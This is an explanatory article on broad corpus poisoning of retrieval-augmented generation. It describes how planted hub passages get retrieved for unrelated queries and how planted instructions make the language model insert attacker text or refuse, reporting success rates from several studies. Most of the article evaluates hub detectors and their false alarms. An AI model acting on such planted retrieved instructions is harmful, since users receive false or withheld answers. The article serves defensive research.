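# Anomaly detection against broad corpus poisoning in retrieval-augmented generation, and the cost of its false alarms

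## How a few planted documents can spoil retrieval for most queries

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions using a language model and a searchable collection of documents. For each question, the system looks up a handful of documents and puts them in the model's context, the text the model processes before it writes. The model can then use material that is newer or more specialised than its training data, and an operator can update the system by changing the documents, without retraining the model. Microsoft's Bing Copilot and the AI Overviews in Google Search both use RAG.

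Many of these collections take in text from the open web, so outsiders may be able to add to them. Corpus poisoning means adding or altering documents so that retrieval or the answers go wrong. Some attackers target a single question, such as who runs a certain company, while others try to spoil the answers to most questions at once. People usually assume that an operator would soon notice such a broad attack. That depends on what the attack does to the system, which records show it, and how often harmless events look the same.

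### One query through a RAG system

Suppose a shop runs an assistant on its help pages. Before customers ask anything, the operator splits the pages into documents, the units that the system stores and retrieves. These are usually short passages. In *UniC-RAG*, for example, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) split a copy of Wikipedia into 47.8 million documents of 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word).

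A model called a retriever then turns every document into an embedding, which is a vector, or list, of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Developers train the retriever so that texts on the same topic get arrows that point in similar directions.

Now a customer asks how to return a pair of shoes. The retriever turns the question into a vector q in the same space and compares it with the vector d of each document. A common measure is cosine similarity:

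cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q · d is the inner product, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and ‖q‖ is the length of the vector, also called its norm. The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at a right angle. Some systems rank by the inner product alone, without the division, so a longer document vector scores higher for every query vector that points even roughly the same way.

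The system sorts the documents by score and keeps the k highest, known as the top-k. In the experiments below, k is mostly between 5 and 20. The system adds these documents to the question, and the language model writes its answer from the combined text.

Documents are ranked relative to each other, so a document about neither shoes nor returns can still be retrieved if it outscores the one that would otherwise take the last of the k places. Being retrieved doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds, because the model also receives the other retrieved documents and may base its answer on those.

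### Broad poisoning, targeted poisoning and hubs

Targeted poisoning is corpus poisoning meant to affect chosen queries, queries on one topic, or queries containing a trigger (a word or phrase the attacker picks in advance). Broad poisoning is meant to degrade results for a large share of all queries.

A broad attack requires documents that are retrieved for unrelated questions. A document that appears in the top-k of unusually many queries is a hub, and its hub rate is the share of a given set of queries whose top-k contains it. Hubs also arise without an attacker. In the shop's collection, a general page on how to contact customer service might well be retrieved for questions about shoes, refunds and lost passwords, which would make it a harmless, natural hub.

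### Why one vector can lie close to many unrelated queries

A hub can exist because embeddings of real text are not spread evenly in all directions. If unrelated questions pointed in unrelated directions, no single vector could be near most of them. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the embeddings of language models often crowd into a narrow cone. Even questions about different things share features such as their language, their length and the fact that they are questions, and some of this similarity ends up in their vectors.

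A little arithmetic shows how much this helps an attacker. Take n query vectors of length 1, and let c be the average cosine similarity between two different ones. Of all possible directions, the direction of their mean vector has the highest average similarity to the whole set, and that average is

√(1/n + (1 − 1/n) c)

which is close to √c when n is large. If two random questions have a similarity of 0.25 on average, the vector in the middle has an average similarity of 0.5 to them. It is twice as close to a typical question as another question would be. If the embeddings were spread evenly, c would be near zero and the advantage would all but disappear.

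A hub with a similarity of 0.5 to a query may score below a document that answers the question, but it can often still be retrieved because it only has to outscore the weakest of the top k passages. In Natural Questions, a widely used set of search questions paired with Wikipedia passages, a test question has 1.2 relevant passages on average. When k is 20, loosely related passages therefore fill nearly all the other places.

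Ordinary sentences rarely fall in the middle of the cone, so attackers use a computer to search for text that does. An attacker who can plant several documents can also aim each one at a different group of similar questions. Because c is higher within a group, each document is closer to the questions it targets.

### How far the attacks reach

Zhong, Huang and colleagues started this line of research in 2023 with *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. They optimised 50-token passages against one set of questions, inserted them into a corpus, and then tested the retriever on new questions. They counted the attack as successful on a question if at least one planted passage reached the top 20 results. Their figures therefore measure only retrieval, not the answers a language model would have given.

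The weakest retriever tested was a version of Contriever trained on raw text, without labelled question-answer pairs. On Natural Questions, which has a corpus of about 2.7 million passages, one planted passage hit 84.2% of the test questions and ten hit 98.1%. On MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million web passages, one planted passage hit 75.2%.

The passages also worked on subjects the attacker had never seen. Zhong and colleagues inserted 50 passages optimised on Natural Questions into other collections, again with Contriever as the retriever. These were retrieved for 94.1% of the questions in a financial collection of about 57,000 passages and 97.2% in a collection of 522,000 from the question forum Quora. A larger corpus gave no protection, as the rate was 97.9% in a fact-checking collection of 5.4 million passages. The lowest rate, 69.6%, came from the smallest collection, which has fewer than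 9,000 passages. Its queries are whole arguments of nearly 200 words, which may be why passages fitted to short questions did worse there.

The attack was much less effective against other retrievers. With 50 planted passages on Natural Questions, it succeeded on between 18.8% and 34.3% of questions for DPR and ANCE, which were trained on labelled pairs. It took 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, for the attack to succeed on at least half of the questions for every retriever. With 50 longer passages, it succeeded on 20.1% of questions for ColBERT, which stores several vectors per text. It succeeded on none for BM25, an older method that scores documents by the words they share with the query and uses no embeddings.

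The attack also depends on knowing the retriever. When Zhong and colleagues tried passages made for one retriever on a closely related one, the attack succeeded on fewer than 0.5% of questions, and across different families of retriever the passages had no effect. Attackers can often find out which retriever a system uses, since many popular ones are free to download, but the headline success rates overstate the risk to an operator with a private or unusual retriever.

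Zhang and colleagues showed that, in text-to-image search, a single point in an embedding space can be the top match for most queries. They made one hub image from 100 queries, and it ranked first for over 21,000 of 25,000 test queries (84%). An attacker has far more freedom to make small adjustments to an image than to 50 tokens of text, so this figure can't be applied directly to documents.

In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the original attack code, which builds on a word-substitution technique called HotFlip, and largely confirmed the 2023 results of Zhong and colleagues. The one large exception was Contriever-ms, a version of Contriever with further training on MS MARCO. Zhong and colleagues had reported that one passage hit 0.5% of Natural Questions, but in the rerun it hit 48.4%. Li and colleagues suspect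 a misprint, though a single misprint would not explain everything, because all six of their figures for this retriever were higher than the originals. With 50 passages on MS MARCO, the rate was 95.3%, not the 34.9% originally reported.

The reproduction also sped up the attack, cutting the computing time for one passage from four hours to 15 minutes. It dropped the assumption that the attacker has a set of user questions to work from. Li and colleagues used other passages in place of the questions and found that corrupting 0.01% of a corpus could sometimes do great damage, depending on the retriever and the size of the corpus.

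Most of the same authors returned to the subject in 2026 with retrievers built from large language models, which have been replacing older, smaller ones. For all three sets of results, the table shows the percentage of Natural Questions test queries for which at least one of 50 planted passages reached the top 20, in a corpus of about 2.7 million passages. In every case the attacker had full access to the retriever.

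| Retriever | 2023 original | 2025 reproduction | 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.4 | 99.2 | 94.8 |
| Contriever-ms | 80.9 | 96.0 | – |
| ANCE | 34.3 | 34.5 | – |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 28.3 | 24.4 | – |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 18.8 | 7.0 | – |
| BGE-M3 | – | – | 21.2 |
| DIVER (built from a language model) | – | – | 20.7 |
| Linq (built from a language model) | – | – | 14.8 |
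| ReasonEmbed (built from a language model) | – | – | 11.9 |
| Qwen3 (built from a language model) | – | – | 5.2 |
| ReasonIR (built from a language model) | – | – | 3.8 |
| GTE (built from a language model) | – | – | 0.0 |

On MS MARCO the gap was wider still, with 89.3% for Contriever and no more than 10.1% for any retriever built from a large language model. The high figures that made this attack famous therefore come mostly from one retriever and its close relatives. An operator who has moved to a recent retriever is much less exposed to the 2023 method.

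The new backbone may not fully explain the resistance to attack, since BGE-M3 is of the older type and did about as well as DIVER. Li and colleagues describe full access to the retriever as the worst case for the defender. That holds for the attack they ran, but another could do better. Retrievers that resist a search for odd strings of tokens may still be vulnerable to a document in plain prose.

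### From the retrieved document to the answer

A planted nonsense passage can rank in the top 20 without changing the answer. Geng and colleagues designed their 2025 attack to change the answer as well. They planted 100 texts, each with one part to get it retrieved and another to instruct the language model what to write, and targeted 500 chosen questions on varied subjects. The main experiments used Contriever as the retriever, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters as the language model, and four corpora ranging from 3.7 million to 47.8 million documents.

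On average, at least one planted text reached the top-k for 93.2% of the questions, and the attacker's text appeared in 81.2% of the answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two places, more than 90% of the answers went wrong. On the largest corpus, with five documents per question, planted texts were retrieved for 87.6% of the questions and changed 68.2% of the answers. But with DPR as the retriever and HotpotQA as the corpus, planted texts reached the top five for only 61% to 64% of the questions, and the share of changed answers was only a little lower. Retrieving more documents did not weaken the attack, because all 100 planted texts had the same purpose and a longer list had room for more of them.

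Geng and colleagues also ran the 2023 method in the same setting. Its passages reached the top-k for 54% to 99% of the questions, but the success rate for answers was 0%. An answer counted as a success only if it included a certain web link, and the 2023 passages contain nothing that would put the link there. The test would therefore have missed any answers that got worse because the passages pushed useful documents out of the top-k.

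Another limit on the attack's breadth is that Geng and colleagues scored it on the same 500 questions for which they had optimised the texts, or five questions per text. When they reworded the questions, retrieval in the top five stayed high on three corpora but dropped from 84.4% to 68.8% on MS MARCO. An attacker who does not know what users will ask should expect lower rates than those reported for the original questions. The attack has also been tried only on Contriever and DPR, so these results don't show how it would affect the retrievers at the bottom of the table.

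*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a much weaker attacker, who could plant only one document, had no access to the system and didn't know the questions. The attack is targeted at questions about a single source document, such as a medical article or a financial report, which the planted document imitates. It is still relevant to broad poisoning because the planted document reads as normal prose and the experiment used a recent retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, with GPT-4o mini to write the answers.

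When Chen and colleagues targeted everything in the source document, the planted document reached the top five in 40.2% of trials on biomedical literature, 40.5% on financial reports and 89.7% on recent events. The false claim then appeared in 46.8%, 42.7% and 17.5% of the answers. These answer rates seem to count only the trials in which the planted document reached the top five, since the paper leaves them undefined wherever retrieval was zero. If so, multiplying the two rates gives a false answer in roughly 19%, 17% and 16% of all trials. The recent-events collection had slightly fewer false answers than the other two, despite having by far the highest retrieval rate. In the same biomedical trials, an adapted version of the 2023 attack reached the top five more often than the new document (48.9%), but only 14.9% of the answers that followed contained the false claim.

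Retrieval rates alone therefore overstate the harm from passages that the model ignores, and they can understate the harm from a document that has a modest retrieval rate but is very persuasive once retrieved.

### What a broad attack leaves behind

The clearest sign of poisoning is that the same documents come up for unrelated queries, which an operator can look for by counting how often each document comes up. This sign is weaker when the attack is spread over more documents. Zhang's image came first for 84% of queries. If fifty passages together reach 94% of questions, each needs to come up for only about 2% of questions on average, or somewhat more if several appear in the same list. In the attack by Geng and colleagues, each text had to cover about 1% of the chosen questions.

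A hub that displaces the usual documents may also change the similarity scores at the top of the list, and its vector may be unusual. *BadRAG* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites an argument by Zhong and colleagues that, in systems that rank by inner product, a planted passage needs an exceptionally large norm because no vector can point toward many different queries at once. If the system ranks by cosine similarity, the norm cancels out and gives the attacker no advantage.

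The planted text can look wrong. The passages from the 2026 tests are strings of broken words in several languages and scripts, which anyone who opened the document would recognise as junk. Zhong and colleagues acknowledged that their passages were unnatural, which made simple defences possible, and warned that later attackers might write fluently. This has partly happened. When Chen and colleagues had a language model rank the planted documents of seven methods by fluency, their own came near the top and the 2023 method near the bottom, but their document serves a targeted attack. The universal texts of 2025 still contain an optimised string, and all 100 repeat the same instruction, which could also give them away.

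Finally, the planted documents change the model's answers, and refusals are the easiest change to count. When Geng and colleagues designed their texts to make the model refuse, it refused between 85% and 98% of the chosen HotpotQA questions. Xue and colleagues found that GPT-4's refusal rate rose from almost zero to 74.6% on questions that contained their trigger, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 92.6% to 19.1%. Wrong answers are harder to detect, because an operator seldom has the right answer to compare with, and a fluent but false reply about a refund looks much like a true one in the logs.

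### How to score a detector

A detector scores each item (a document, query or answer) and flags it when the score passes a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags. Recall is the share of malicious items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the detector scores a random malicious item above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ordering. Because AUROC does not depend on a threshold, it is useful for comparing detectors, but it can hide poor performance at the threshold an operator uses.

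The same detector can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In a corpus of one million documents, 50 of them planted, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would find 45 of the planted documents but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision would be below 0.5%, and a reviewer would have to open more than 200 documents for every planted one found.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on what the detector examines. If the same attack puts a planted document into the top-k of 94% of queries, and a second detector with the same two rates examines queries, nearly all its alarms during the attack are correct. This is probably why a broad attack seems so easy to catch. When there is no attack, the second detector still flags one query in a hundred, and all of those alarms are false.

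### The claim that always-retrieved documents are easy to detect

Xue and colleagues state the common assumption in their introduction. They write that earlier attacks produce passages that are retrieved for any query, related or not, which leaves the system "always being compromised, which is not stealthy". They contrast this with their own method, whose passages are retrieved only when a query contains the trigger.

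They offer no evidence for this claim. They ran no detector on always-retrieved passages and report no false positive rate. Their appendix tests two defences, one based on the norm of the vector and one on how fluent the text is, but only against their own triggered passages, which neither defence separated well from clean ones. The argument about large norms gives a reason to expect that the norm-based defence would catch always-retrieved passages more easily, but they did not test this, and the argument applies only to systems that rank by inner product.

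They also don't define stealth. Later in the paper, they call a passage less stealthy if it is retrieved only when one specific trigger appears, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint about passages that are retrieved all the time.

The intuition behind the claim is still reasonable, because a fault that affects nearly every query gives an operator many chances to notice it. A testable version of the claim is that a detector can reach high recall on broad attacks at a false positive rate low enough for reviewers to keep up with the alarms. The easiest case to detect is a single hub document that ranks first for 84% of queries. A hundred documents that are each retrieved for one query in a hundred are harder to detect, and the sentence in *BadRAG* does not distinguish between these cases.

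## Detecting poisoned documents by how often they are retrieved

To look for hubs, an operator runs a large set of queries, records which documents reach the top-k each time, and inspects the ones that appear far more often than the rest. This requires no examples of earlier attacks, and nobody has to read the whole collection, but it also flags natural hubs because they have high counts too.

### From counts to scores

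Each query retrieves k documents, so Q queries produce Q × k retrievals. A document's hub rate is the number of queries that retrieve it, divided by Q. The average hub rate in an index of N documents is therefore always k/N. With 5,000 documents and k = 20, for example, it is 0.4%.

The operator needs to know how much retrieval counts normally vary to decide which ones are unusual. A common measure is the z-score, the number of standard deviations between a value and the mean, but very large values distort it. SAS (2012) gave an example in which one extreme value raised the mean and standard deviation so much that no value had a large z-score, not even the extreme one.

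The median, the middle value of a sorted list, hardly moves when a few values become extreme. The same goes for the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median. For a document with hub rate r, the robust z-score is

z = (r − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor makes the result comparable with an ordinary z-score because, for normally distributed data, 1.4826 times the MAD is about one standard deviation (Real Statistics, *Identifying Outliers using MAD*).

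In a small example, an index holds 11 documents, two of them planted. The operator runs 50 queries with k = 3, which fills 150 places in the results. The nine harmless documents take 7, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10 and 11 places, and the two planted ones take 34 each, a hub rate of 68%. Counts and hub rates give the same z-scores, so the example uses counts. The mean is 13.6 and the standard deviation is 10.1, which gives each planted document an ordinary z-score of only 2.0. The usual cutoffs are 2.5 or 3, so the operator would miss both planted documents.

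The median of the same counts is 9. The distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 25 and 25, and their median is 1. Each planted document therefore has a robust z-score of 25 / 1.4826, or about 16.9.

### Natural hubs and documents that never come up

In real collections, the counts for harmless documents vary much more than in this example. Real embeddings often have a few points with very high counts and many with counts of zero. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) found this pattern in several systems that search for videos by text description. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains that if near neighbours were mostly mutual, each point would be among the k nearest neighbours of about k others, and the counts would spread evenly around k.

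*HypRAG* (2026) measured how often 6,980 queries retrieved each of 100,000 ordinary MS MARCO passages, with k = 10. With one method of condensing a passage into a single vector, 97.45% of the passages were never retrieved. The queries returned 69,800 results in total, so at least 30% of the passages would have gone unretrieved even if every result had been a different passage. Instead, all the results came from about 2,550 passages, each retrieved roughly 27 times on average. Another method of condensing the passages spread the counts much more evenly, so the retriever helps determine how many natural hubs an index has.

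Part of the cause is geometric. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) used skewness, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, to measure how lopsided the counts were. For one set of random synthetic vectors, the skewness was 11.62, and scaling every vector to length 1 reduced it to 0.37. Systems that rank by cosine similarity already ignore length, so their natural hubs probably come more from embeddings crowding into a narrow cone, where a harmless document can lie near the middle by chance.

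If more than half of the documents in the index are never retrieved, the median and the MAD of the retrieval counts are both zero, and the robust z-score would require dividing by zero. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, tested a simpler filter that avoids this. It takes the median of only the positive counts and removes every document whose count is more than twice that median.

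### How Cisco's detector counts

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner from Cisco. The scanner's main score is a robust z-score of how often a document appears in search results, weighted so that an appearance counts for more if the document ranks high or lies very close to the query. If the system reorders its results before passing them to the language model, the scanner can count appearances in the reordered list.

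The operator also has to choose the test queries. In the published tests, half of the scanner's 10,000 queries were the vectors of randomly chosen items in the index, and half were the centres of clusters of similar items. The scanner can also use real queries if the operator has them.

The results of Li, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the choice of test queries matters a great deal. Their filter used a sample of stored document vectors as test queries. When the planted vectors lay where the stored documents were concentrated, the filter cut their share of top-10 places from 53–77% to 2–7%. When the planted vectors lay closer to where people's questions tend to fall, the filter worked less well, cutting the share from 93% to 92% on one corpus, from 81% to 68% on another, and from 39% to 17% on a third. Questions and documents occupy somewhat different regions of the embedding space, so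 test queries made from documents can miss a hub that real users' questions would retrieve constantly. An operator with a log of real questions should include them in the scan.

Cisco's scanner adds a measure of how widely a document's appearances spread across topics. It sorts the test queries into C clusters and works out p_c, the share of the document's appearances that came from cluster c. The spread is the Shannon entropy of these shares, divided by its largest possible value:

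spread = −Σ p_c ln p_c / ln C

Suppose the shop from the earlier example has four clusters of questions, about returns, delivery, payment and sizes. A page retrieved 12 times, three times in each cluster, has a spread of 1. If all 12 retrievals are for questions about returns, the spread is 0. If nine are for returns and one is for each of the other clusters, the spread is 0.60.

In Cisco's tests, hubs planted to reach all kinds of queries had a spread of 0.92, against 0.06 for hubs aimed at one subject. The measure helps against broad attacks but does little against narrow ones. Habler and colleagues expect ordinary documents to have a low spread, but they don't report the spread of natural hubs. A harmless document near the middle of the cone could have a high spread for the same geometric reason as a planted one.

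Another check adds a little random noise to the queries and measures whether a document keeps its places in the results. Hubs optimised directly for retrieval lost less than 4% of their appearances, while hubs made by averaging document vectors changed by as much as 68%. Habler and colleagues conclude that the check catches the averaged hubs. However, the scanner treats high stability as suspicious, so it's unclear how their low stability scores would expose them.

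### Results in small galleries

Habler and colleagues planted hubs in three searchable collections, which they call galleries. Two held images and the third held finance texts. They made the hubs using the method of Zhang and colleagues in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024). A program adjusted each vector directly until it was as similar as possible to 200 varied queries. The vectors did not correspond to any actual image or text, and the attack included no step to avoid the detector.

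Success was measured at an alert budget, the fixed number or share of items that reviewers agree to inspect. The scanner ranks every item in the gallery by how suspicious it looks, and the reviewers open the highest-ranked ones.

| Gallery | Items | Planted hubs | Alert budget | Items reviewed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 (images) | 5,010 | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 90% | 90% |
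| Food-101 (images) | 5,010 | 10 | 0.4% | 20 | 50% | 100% |
| MS-COCO (images) | 5,008 | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| MS-COCO (images) | 5,008 | 10 | 0.4% | 20 | 50% | 100% |
| FiQA (text) | 5,005 | 5 | 0.1% | 5 | 100% | 100% |

These results are strong for a method that doesn't use content, but they benefit from budgets set at exactly one or two times the number of planted hubs, which a real operator doesn't know. If reviewers opened the top ten items of a clean gallery, all ten would be false alarms.

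On Food-101, the count alone found 40% of the hubs with a budget of five items and 80% with ten. Adding the spread raised these figures to 50% and 100%. A budget of five can't do better than 50%, because there were ten hubs. For the same reason, the paper's claim that a 0.1% budget caught all the planted hubs in the image galleries can't be right. The complete scanner found only 90% with ten items, so its other checks may have lowered one hub's rank.

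Habler and colleagues then raised the share of planted items from 0.1% to 30% and scored the galleries using only the robust z-score. They added a collection of computer code and another of medical abstracts. The table gives the AUROC.

| Share planted | Food-101 | MS-COCO | FiQA | CodeSearchNet (code) | PubMed (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
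| 5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 20% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Habler and colleagues call the results in the first row perfect, but an AUROC that rounds to 1.00 still allows errors near the top of the list. In a gallery of 5,000 harmless items and ten planted hubs, ten harmless items could outrank one of the hubs and the AUROC would still be 0.9998. Reviewers who could check only the top ten items would miss that hub.

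The AUROC falls as the planted share grows partly because the planted items compete for the same places. If they make up 2% of the index and take every place, each has 50 times the average count. If they make up 30%, each can have at most 3.3 times the average. The planted items also shift the median and the MAD, which the scanner uses as its baseline. Chang, Habler and Narajala write in a Cisco blog post that the median-based score gave consistent results at varying levels of contamination. This holds for the image galleries but not for the text collections, where the AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.80.

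As Habler and colleagues argue, an attacker is unlikely to supply 30% of a corpus, and a simple daily count of new documents should reveal one who did. The attacks of 2023 and 2025 needed far less than 2% of the corpus.

### When harmless hubs fill the review list

One test in the same paper shows that a detector can rank planted items well and still fail. Habler and colleagues built a gallery containing 15 harmless hubs that were retrieved for all kinds of queries and ten planted hubs that each dominated one subject. With a review budget of ten items, recall was 0% because harmless hubs filled the whole list.

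The AUROC in this test was 0.995, which means that a planted hub outranked 99.5% of the harmless items on average. In a gallery of about 5,000, the remaining 0.5% is about 25 items, enough to fill a list of ten. The planted hubs ranked near the top, but below the items that reviewers read.

Recall rose to 100% when the scanner used only queries from the targeted subject. But an operator doesn't know which subject an attacker has chosen. Reviewing ten items for each of Food-101's 101 categories would mean opening 1,010 items, a fifth of the gallery.

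Rescaling similarities so that popular items come up less often does not solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues found that several known methods of doing this failed against hubs aimed at a particular concept, even though the attacker had not designed the hubs to evade them.

By default, the scanner rates every item at or above the 99th percentile of suspicion as high risk. A percentile only ranks items against others in the same index, so about 1% of any index gets this verdict, whether or not anyone has attacked it. In a clean index of one million documents, that is about 10,000 false alarms. In the Food-101 gallery, it is about 50 items, at most ten of them planted. An operator needs an absolute threshold to conclude that an index is clean.

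### The audit of one million web passages

Habler and colleagues looked for such a threshold by running the scanner on one million MS MARCO passages with no planted hubs. The 99th percentile of the scores was 2.3, the 99.9th was 5.0, and no passage scored above 10. The hubs planted in the small galleries had scored between 13 and 17, so they recommend investigating anything above 10.

But the two sets of scores come from different indexes. Nobody planted a hub among the million passages, and a robust z-score depends on the median and MAD of the index where it is measured. In a small gallery, 10,000 queries with k = 20 return 200,000 results, or about 40 per item. Across one million passages, the same number of results averages 0.2 per passage, and at least 80% of the passages are never retrieved. The median count is therefore zero, as it would be for any scan of fewer than 25,000 queries,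 and the paper doesn't explain how the score handles a zero median.

A hub among the million passages might therefore score much higher than 17, or lower than 10. The reported separation of 5.8 times between planted hubs and clean data doesn't resolve this uncertainty. The audit does measure the scores of harmless passages at scale, and about 1,000 of them reached 5.0 or more. The same paper describes scores above 5 as potential threats, so an operator who investigated every such score would get roughly 1,000 false alarms from a clean web index of this size.

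Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, ran a fairer test by placing planted hubs and harmless documents in the same index, using 100,000 text documents on finance, Covid-19, scientific claims and nutrition. Cisco's detector found every planted hub at a cutoff of 0.4%, which flags about 400 documents in this corpus. One of the two sets of hubs had 24 members, so at least 94% of those alarms would have been false. The planted hubs were again vectors with no corresponding text.

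Pathak and Sharma also measured natural hubs, which they defined as the 1,000 harmless documents with the highest reverse-neighbour counts, or the top 1%. On a robust z-score of these counts, the median natural hub scored 6 and the 99th percentile was 16. Habler and colleagues note that a score of 6 would be a one-in-500-million event if the scores followed a bell curve.

### Checking documents before they enter the index

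With periodic scans, users may receive answers based on a planted document before the next scan. Habler and colleagues list a check during indexing as future work, and Pathak and Sharma built one. Their admission gate scores each new document before anyone can retrieve it and holds suspicious ones for review.

The gate compares documents with M sentinel queries, a fixed sample that stands in for the questions users ask. For each sentinel q_j, it stores a threshold τ_j, the similarity of the document now in the last of the k places. A new document d would enter the top-k for that sentinel if its similarity to q_j is higher than τ_j. Its hub score is the share of sentinels for which this happens:

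h(d) = (1/M) Σ 1[d · q_j > τ_j]

The sum runs over all M sentinels, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. All vectors have length 1, so the inner product equals the cosine similarity. The result is the hub rate the document would have if the operator added it to the corpus.

Pathak and Sharma used 5,571 sentinels, made up of 500 topic centres and about half of the collection's questions, and set k = 10. They chose the threshold that would hold back 1% of 5,000 randomly chosen harmless documents. It came to 0.0007, or about four sentinels (0.0007 × 5,571 = 3.9).

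A threshold of four is well above the average, because 5,571 sentinels fill only 55,710 top-ten places, or 0.56 per document in a corpus of 100,000. A document that came up for 1% of queries would enter the top ten for about 56 sentinels. If a broad attack were spread over a hundred such documents, the gate should hold back every one of them, as long as the sentinels resemble users' queries. An attacker could still use many more documents, each retrieved for fewer queries, but Pathak and Sharma did not test this.

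### What the gate catches and how much it slows indexing

The gate caught all 24 hubs designed to be retrieved for every kind of query. Pathak and Sharma also aimed hubs at single topics and made them appear less often for other queries. The gate caught all of these hubs when they reached 59% of their topic's queries and 6.6% of all sentinels, and 92.5% of them when they reached 25% of their topic's queries and 1.1% of all sentinels.

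These attacks adjusted vectors directly. Pathak and Sharma also used HotFlip, the word-substitution technique behind the 2023 attack, to produce text strings of 32 tokens. Over five runs, the gate caught between 79% and 100% of them, with an average of 91%. The strings were gibberish aimed at single topics, so the experiment doesn't show how well the gate would handle fluent text or text aimed at all queries.

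Detection also varied by retriever. At the main setting, the gate caught all the hubs aimed at single topics on four of the five retrievers tested, but only 58% on e5-large, whose embeddings crowd most tightly into a cone. In all these tests, the attacker's queries differed from the sentinels but came from the same collections and covered the same topics. The sentinels may therefore match the attack better than they would in practice, where users' questions can also change over time.

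The gate adds little to indexing time. On a laptop, scoring a document and updating the stored thresholds took 0.9 of the 29.3 milliseconds needed to index it, or 3.1%. Turning the text into a vector took most of the rest. In a separate test that left out this step and ran eight threads at once, the gate slowed indexing by 29%, from 4,951 to 3,523 documents per second. An operator would notice the slowdown when loading a large collection of ready-made vectors, but not when embedding a few new pages a day.

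Scoring time depends on the number of sentinels and hardly changes as the corpus grows. The gate worked with the approximate search that large systems use to save time. Switching from exact to approximate search changed 1.2% of its decisions, none of them about planted hubs. More than half of the changes involved natural hubs, which tend to lie close to the threshold.

### Which harmless documents the gate holds back

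An overall false positive rate of about 1% hides large differences between kinds of document. Pathak and Sharma measured four groups at the same threshold:

| Harmless documents | Tested | Held back | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hubs | 1,000 | 862 | 86.2% |
| Definitions and overviews | 1,500 | 16 | 1.1% |
| Random documents from the corpus | 2,000 | 24 | 1.2% |
| Passages from Simple English Wikipedia | 1,500 | 0 | 0.0% |

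In a second corpus of general web and encyclopedia text, the gate held back 93.6% of natural hubs, 0.9% of overviews and 1.1% of random documents.

The high rate for natural hubs is expected, since Pathak and Sharma selected them for their high counts and the gate also works by counting. Natural hubs are 1% of the corpus, so the 86.2% of them that the gate holds back make up 0.86% of all documents. If the random sample contains natural hubs in the same proportion as the corpus, they cause about 70% of the gate's false alarms. Users also need these documents more often than most. The median natural hub enters the top ten for about six sentinels, roughly 11 times the average.

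Pathak and Sharma worried that a gate would block glossaries and introductions, but the 1.1% rate suggests that it lets most of them through. A text can cover a subject in general terms without its vector being near the middle of the cone. However, they removed natural hubs from the group of overviews before testing it, so the rate leaves out the overviews that the gate would be most likely to block. An operator with many general help pages could therefore see more false alarms than the table suggests.

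### Why the count cannot identify the attacker

Hub rate measures how widely a document is retrieved, but not why. A harmless document and a planted one that would each enter the top ten for six sentinels get the same score, so no threshold can admit one and hold back the other.

This matters most for quiet attacks. The 99th percentile hub rate for natural hubs was 0.29%, or about 16 sentinels. Planted hubs aimed at one topic averaged 21.1%, or about 1,175 sentinels, when the attacker did not try to limit their reach. A threshold of 17 sentinels would let through about 99% of natural hubs and should still stop planted documents that reach 1% of all queries, though Pathak and Sharma did not report results for such a threshold. The 86.2% rate thus partly results from setting the threshold at four.

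A higher threshold would miss more planted hubs. Among those that reached a quarter of their topic's queries, 7.5% already scored too low to be caught at a threshold of four sentinels, and lower than the median natural hub. Catching them would require a lower threshold, which would hold back more natural hubs.

Telling the two apart requires information beyond the retrieval count. Chang and colleagues recommend scanning flagged documents for malicious content. A scan can find hidden instructions aimed at the language model, but false claims in ordinary prose are harder to recognise. Pathak and Sharma suggest using provenance, a record of where each document came from and how far the operator trusts that source. A high-scoring page from the shop's own support team could then go straight into the index, while a reviewer would check a page with the same score from an unknown account.

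Provenance is a poor filter by itself. If an operator rejected every document from an untrusted source, the false positive rate would stay at or below 1% only if at least 99% of harmless documents came from sources already marked as trusted. Provenance is more useful as a second check on documents the gate has flagged. If 90% of the harmless documents flagged came from trusted sources, checking only the flagged documents from other sources would cut false alarms by 90%. Pathak and Sharma did not test this combination, and it would miss documents planted through a hijacked trusted account. It would also help little with a collection gathered from the open web, where most natural hubs come from sources the operator knows nothing about.

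## Detecting an attack from retrieval scores and document features

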